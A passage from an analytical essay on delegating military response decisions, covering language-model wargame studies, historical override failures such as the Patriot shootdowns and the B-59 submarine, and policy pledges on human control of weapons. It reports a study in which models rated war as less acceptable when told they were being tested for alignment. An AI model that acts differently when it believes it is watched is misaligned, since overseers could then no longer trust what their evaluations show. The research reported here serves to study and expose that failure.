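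Some patterns hold across models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games played by four models that differed a good deal in how often they went to war. Having several rival powers in the game made war more likely with every model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A planner could have foreseen that war would become more likely, but would have needed to test the particular model to know by how much.

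### The same question again

A leader could test whether her system's advice is predictable by giving it the same question more than once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, a model recommended that a nuclear-armed state do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of these prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

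Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in even 2 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a government could probably get steadier answers by keeping the order fixed and reducing the randomness. Those answers would not necessarily be more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

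The answers depended on the country too. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of that may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. (The paper counts Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, which Schwartz and Horowitz do not.)

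Prompt wording that has nothing to do with strategy can change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a contest between a nuclear-armed state and one that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the armed state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, and the rest of the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37 per cent.

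Models from the same company also differed. In an evenly balanced contest with English prompts, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 never. A ministry that switched between them to save money would also change its launch policy. Five other models were easy to predict because they launched in most runs whatever the language. However, the set-up was extreme. In the prompt, the launch was a move in a game, the model's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians.

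Thirty runs are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. If a model never launches in 30 runs, its true launch rate could still be almost 10 per cent. A tester would need about three million runs without a launch to be fairly confident that the rate was below one in a million, and the result would apply only to the wording and model version tested.

Another difficulty is that models may behave differently because someone is testing them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied five things, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average over 6,400 answers was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start lowered every model's score and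 brought the average down to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without this sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included.

These models are newer than Payne's, so the sensitivity has not disappeared as models have improved. A finished military system would have fixed wording and a fixed version, which would remove some of the variation. But deadlines, goals and the state of the battle would still change from one crisis to the next, and several of these experiments found that such changes affect how models behave.

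### What testing can find

Engineers can test a simple rule completely. If the patrol vessel's program takes ten yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a ship has crossed the line and whether it is moving, a computer can run all 1,024 combinations in a moment. Nobody can do that with a language model, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. This difference is a strong argument for fixed rules where a rule is needed at all. But the test covers only the inputs the designers chose. If no input shows whether the engine has failed, the vessel will pass all 1,024 tests and still fire on the cutter.

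Simulation can reveal bad combinations of rules. The owner doesn't know the neighbour's program, but it can run its own against every program the neighbour might plausibly have. This would immediately show the danger of pairing two programs that both escalate. The owner could then limit its vessel, for example by never letting it go above step 3 whatever the other side does. Ministers still could not predict how a confrontation would unfold, but they would know the worst their own vessel could do, as long as its sensors and software worked.

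Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulations that use language models. League and Dawson want many more games, run like scientific experiments, with controls and enough repetitions to measure the effect of chance. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, accepts open-ended wargames as a way to find a model's failures but argues that they cannot show the model is safe. Using a model as referee as well creates a particular problem, because its output then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin would not let such games influence plans or crisis decisions without a separate safety case that outsiders can audit. That position seems sounder for any system that could fire a weapon, because a game can end well even when the model has a fault.

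People surprise their leaders too. The US Department of Defense's *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis* lists subordinates who could have made the Cuban crisis worse without their leaders' knowledge. The CIA continued sabotage missions against Fidel Castro's government. A Soviet submarine commander prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo after American ships dropped practice depth charges. Another officer aboard, Vasili Arkhipov, voted against it, according to Arms Control Wonk. When Kennedy learned on 27 October that an American U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace, he said there was always somebody who "doesn't get the word", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*.

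Language models should therefore be compared with human officers, but most experiments on them don't include that comparison. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and they point out that experts can also disagree sharply. A group of admirals asked the same question in five different weeks might not do much better than 43 per cent.

Officers differ, however, which can be a protection. Another man on Petrov's shift might have reported an attack, and another on Arkhipov's submarine might have voted to fire. But a hundred captains are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night, whereas patrol vessels running the same program would all make it if they met the same conditions. Once engineers had found the fault, they could correct it in every vessel at once, while no one corrected the launch schedule at Vandenberg.

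## Can a delegated response be stopped?

Nobody can foresee every case in which a response rule will go wrong, so a government that delegates a response usually wants a way to stop it. The table compares four cases in which somebody tried to stop a delegated response, or could have.

| Case | Who could stop it | Time available | What they knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German invasion plan, 1 August 1914 | Kaiser Wilhelm II | About six hours | A false report that Britain would keep France neutral | A few hours' pause, then the invasion |
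| Soviet submarine B-59, 27 October 1962 | The captain and senior officers aboard | Probably minutes | Nothing from Moscow | No torpedo fired |
| US Patriot battery, 23 March 2003 | The battery's crew | About a minute | A computer's wrong label for an aircraft | Two British airmen dead |
| Iranian strikes on Gulf states, March 2026 | Unclear | Days | Whom the strikes were hitting | More strikes |

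### The Kaiser and the railways

Germany's 1914 war plan sent most of the army through Belgium against France, even if the quarrel was with Russia. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) describes how the general staff fixed each day's destination beforehand, which made the war look like a matter of timetables.

On the afternoon of 1 August, Wilhelm had just signed the mobilisation order when a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London. The ambassador had misunderstood vague remarks by the British foreign secretary and reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Wilhelm called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, and told him to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. If Wilhelm insisted, he would get "a disorganized mob of armed men", in HistoryNet's translation.

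Wilhelm did stop the part of the plan due first, the seizure of neutral Luxembourg's railways. Barbara Tuchman writes in *The Guns of August* (1962) that one company had already crossed the border and taken a station at seven that evening. Half an hour later, more soldiers drove up and told them it was a mistake. Late that night Wilhelm learned from a telegram from King George V that Britain had offered nothing. He told Moltke he could now do as he liked, and the invasion went ahead.

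Historians disagree about whether Moltke was right. General Hermann von Staab, who ran the general staff's railway department, learned of the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult. In 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. HistoryNet agrees with him and says Moltke kept quiet about a plan for an eastern attack that the staff had prepared just as carefully. But Stein reports that in 1913 Moltke had cancelled the Great Eastern Deployment, the plan for sending the army against Russia, so in effect Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France.

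Both accounts may be partly right. Staab's department practised rerouting trains every year, so "cannot be done" was probably too strong, and Moltke never asked Staab. But Staab was defending his department's reputation with a timetable that nobody would test, and an army that reaches the Russian border in ten days still needs supplies and a plan of operations. Wilhelm's best chance of keeping the eastern option was in 1913. Stein notes that the political leaders had approved the army's operational planning, so nobody had taken the choice from them without their knowledge.

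Stopping a response is much easier than replacing it. The soldiers in Luxembourg needed only an order to go back, whereas sending the army east needed a plan that no longer existed. Wilhelm was also acting on bad information. If Moltke had obeyed, Germany would have turned its army away from France because of an offer Britain had not made.

### A torpedo that nobody fired

In October 1962 the Soviet navy sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. On the day the U-2 was lost, US destroyers trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The boat had no contact with Moscow, its batteries were almost flat, and the air inside was foul and very hot.

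Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, said war might already have begun overhead and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and the boat's political officer then calmed him down. Other submariners doubted that Savitsky gave any such order.

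Arkhipov himself, in a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive published in 2022, said the danger came after the boat had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns nearby and dropping flares, and Savitsky thought they were attacking. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's reconstruction in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), Savitsky ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo, but a signalman with a searchlight got stuck in the hatch in front of him. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw an American ship signalling an apology.

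It is also unclear when the crew had authority to fire the nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree, and Arkhipov voted against it. In recollections that the historian Svetlana Savranskaya collected for a 2005 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, one captain in the group remembered that they could use the torpedo only on a special order from Moscow. Another remembered a vice-admiral telling them on the quay that they could use it if an attack holed the hull. Under either captain's account, Savitsky had no authority to fire, because he had received no order and his hull was intact. But he could have thought otherwise, and nobody in Moscow could have corrected him. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on B-59 because he had to travel on one of the four boats.

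### One minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was coming in to land there. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They then fired in self-defence, killing both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams.

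The crew had to authorise the launch and could have refused. But the British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that they had about a minute to decide and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider radar picture that other units had. The board thought that the computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

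The army then made firing harder by keeping launchers on standby. Ten days later, according to Scharre's *Army of None*, another Patriot's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare, and did not know that standby was the last safeguard against firing. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

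### Iran's advance instructions

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of his top commanders that day. BB.LV's *Operation Madman* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, describes a plan for such an attack that Khamenei and his officials drew up after the war of June 2025. Iran would first strike Israel, then American bases in Arab countries, and then civilian sites such as airports and hotels. Iran struck all three kinds of target within days. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Revolutionary Guards, who control Iran's ballistic missiles, had also delegated authority far down the ranks in case their leaders died.

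Iranian officers held this authority. They had instructions and decided when to launch, and none of the reports describe a computer making that choice.

On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had to explain why Iran had hit Oman, which had been mediating its nuclear talks with Washington. "What happened in Oman was not our choice", he told Al Jazeera. According to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026), he said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He also said the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so the units can't have been completely out of reach.

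President Masoud Pezeshkian, the chief justice and a senior cleric were temporarily exercising the supreme leader's powers as a council. On 6 March they decided that Iranian forces should stop attacking neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from those countries' territory. Pezeshkian announced this on television the next day and apologised to the neighbours. According to Harisi's *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, he said the council had passed the decision on to the forces.

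The Guards struck the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraqi Kurdistan shortly after the speech, according to Iran International's *Iran war power rift exposed as Guards keep striking Arab neighbors*. The Emirates reported intercepting 119 drones and 15 ballistic missiles that Saturday. Some of these will have come before the speech, but To Vima's *Iran apologises to Gulf states as war escalates regionwide* adds that the Guards reported hitting an air base near Abu Dhabi hours after it. On Sunday, Pezeshkian told state television that the enemy had misinterpreted him. The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) reports that hardliners had put pressure on him, one of them calling his remarks "weak, and unacceptable".

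Several analysts think that Iran's commanders were in control throughout, although this looks like a delegated response that nobody could recall. The Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* points out that Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates on the first day, and hit Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Leaderless units would have fired more sporadically. A regime insider quoted in The Irish Times' *Iran executes Khamenei’s plan to spread regional war* (2026) said that forces on the ground knew their tasks but were still fully co-ordinated with the command centre.

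The opening salvo is good evidence of a central plan but weaker evidence that anyone was commanding the units that day, because officers with target lists and a signal to begin could have fired the same salvo without speaking to each other. Mosaic defence, the doctrine behind the delegation, gives each of Iran's 31 provinces its own Guards command that can fight alone. But *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) explains that the full version is for defeating a land invasion. Long-range missile fire is harder to run province by province. Robert Tollast, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders would know what to do without orders, but in practice still needed some kind of command network, perhaps field telephones or messengers.

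The officials' statements don't help much, because each official had a reason to distort the truth. Araghchi and Pezeshkian wanted Arab governments to blame someone else, and the insider wanted Iran to look in control.

Isolation is a poor explanation for the strikes after 7 March. Pezeshkian gave his order on television, so even a unit with no working line to Tehran could have heard of it. A cautious commander might have ignored a broadcast he couldn't authenticate, but the Guards also had a simpler reason to carry on. They had answered only to Khamenei, as the Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) explains, and he was dead. The order also contained an exception, and a military spokesman promptly said that Iran had hit only countries that had given America space to attack it. An officer who believed that could have kept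 firing and thought he was obeying the order.

The dispute continued after the confusion of the first week. In May, Iran International's *Pezeshkian brands IRGC escalation ‘madness’ as tensions rise in Tehran* (2026) reported another clash between President Pezeshkian and the military leadership over attacks in the Gulf. It therefore seems most likely that Iran carried out a central plan through officers who had advance instructions and some contact with headquarters, and that the president lacked the standing to stop them. Iran's rulers seem to have found their command arrangements inadequate. In August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered the completion of a merger of the two top military headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026), thinks the merger is meant to streamline co-ordination.

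### What an override needs

To stop a response, someone must have enough time, be able to reach whoever or whatever is carrying it out, know something the system has missed, and have the courage to act on it. The Guards had days to hear from Pezeshkian but did not accept his authority. The Patriot crew was authorized to stop its response but did not have time to do so.

An override needs all four of these at once, so it is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose the owner of the patrol vessel estimates that each will be present in 80 per cent of crises, independently of the others. The override would then work in only 41 per cent of crises. Making the radio link perfect would raise that to 51 per cent. In a real attack the failures would tend to happen together, since an enemy that jams the link also uses up the minister's time.

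Extra time helps only if it brings new information. Another ten seconds might have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had seen it turn, but they would have learned nothing by looking at the same wrong label for longer. Arkhipov, by his own account, could see the American signal lamp. The defence minister woken about a cutter also needs independent information, such as a camera feed or a call from the neighbour's coastguard. If her only source is the vessel's report that a ship has crossed the line, she cannot check it and will probably let the vessel fire.

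Designers also have to decide what happens when no message arrives. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers sent out on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio meant no attack. Under Perimeter, losing contact with the high command was a reason to transfer launch authority. The bombers' arrangement is much safer after a false alarm, but an enemy can defeat it by jamming the order to continue. Once a weapon is in flight, there may be no way to stop it. American intercontinental missiles on alert carry no device for destroying them after launch, partly because an enemy might learn to use it.

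Any cancel command raises the same worry, because if the neighbour can imitate the minister's signal, it can switch off the vessel and then cross. Codes and second signatures prevent this but take time. A slow or unreliable override weakens the threat less than one the minister can use at will.

### Contradicting the machine

The Patriot crew's trust in their computer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there are reasons to doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

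People's willingness to defer to the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers worse at overriding a machine than no course. But the study tested members of the public looking at pictures, who faced none of the danger officers might. The task's difficulty and the participants' self-confidence also affected the results.

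In a later test, Colin Holbrook and colleagues found more deference (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). They briefly showed people images of targets and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their answers, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the robot's advice to about 50 per cent after it.

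People who contradict a machine can also be wrong. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, in the middle of a skirmish with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. An override that let frightened people fire against the computer's recommendation would not have helped.

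### What governments have promised

Congress imposed an early limit on automated firing in the defence authorisation act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989. President Ronald Reagan's administration was then planning defences, some of them in space, to hit Soviet missiles soon after launch. The act barred federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting control systems that would let such defences open fire in those early phases "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Congress required this decision even though a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, which would leave a person very little time to make it.

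The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each target. It does call for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. In effect, operators can override the system if they have a communications link to it and enough time.

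Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of the safeguards it lists is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. Read literally, this would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose. But the section sets no penalty for breaking the policy, and it covers AI, which might not include a system that applies a fixed rule to readings from a few seismometers.

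The brief 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use did not provide for inspections. It also did not specify how much a computer could influence the warning that a human relies on when deciding.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, if the American account of their talks in Shenzhen is right. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover conventional weapons too. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. "The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always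 under human control". That principle is so broad that a government could claim to honour it with a weapon that a person had merely switched on.

### Whether the promises would last

A promise to keep humans in control is also a decision made in advance, and the leaders who face the crisis may want something else. Governments have quickly dropped other promises to limit how they fight. In 1930 and again in 1936, the United States accepted rules that forbade submarines from sinking most merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

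The ban on using poison gas held up better. The main powers in Europe had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and they did not use gas on the battlefield during the Second World War, though they had large stocks of it. Each side expected the other to retaliate in kind, and soldiers on both sides disliked gas. A state that automated its weapons in secret could escape such retaliation, because its enemy might never find out.

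Leaders rarely like delegating power, but Khamenei and Eisenhower both did so because they feared an attack that would leave nobody able to give orders. If a president makes a pledge in peacetime, when his communications are good, an adversary can infer little from it about what he would do after losing half his satellites.

Directive 3000.09 requires a senior-level review of new autonomous weapons, but it also lets the deputy defence secretary waive that review "in cases of urgent military need". Officials are most likely to claim such a need in a crisis.

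Restrictions on preparing a system should hold up better than restrictions on using it. By August 1914 the Kaiser's wish to fight Russia alone made no difference, because Moltke had cancelled the eastern plan and the staff had stopped preparing for it. The 1988–89 act similarly cut off planning and money, so a later president who wanted an automatic defence against missiles just after launch would have had no system to switch on.

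That approach works less well against software, because an operator can switch a missile defence to an automatic mode it already has, and a navy could change the patrol vessel's program in an afternoon. It doesn't work at all against delegation to people, because a president could give a general launch authority by signing a letter, as Eisenhower did, and could keep the letter secret for forty years.
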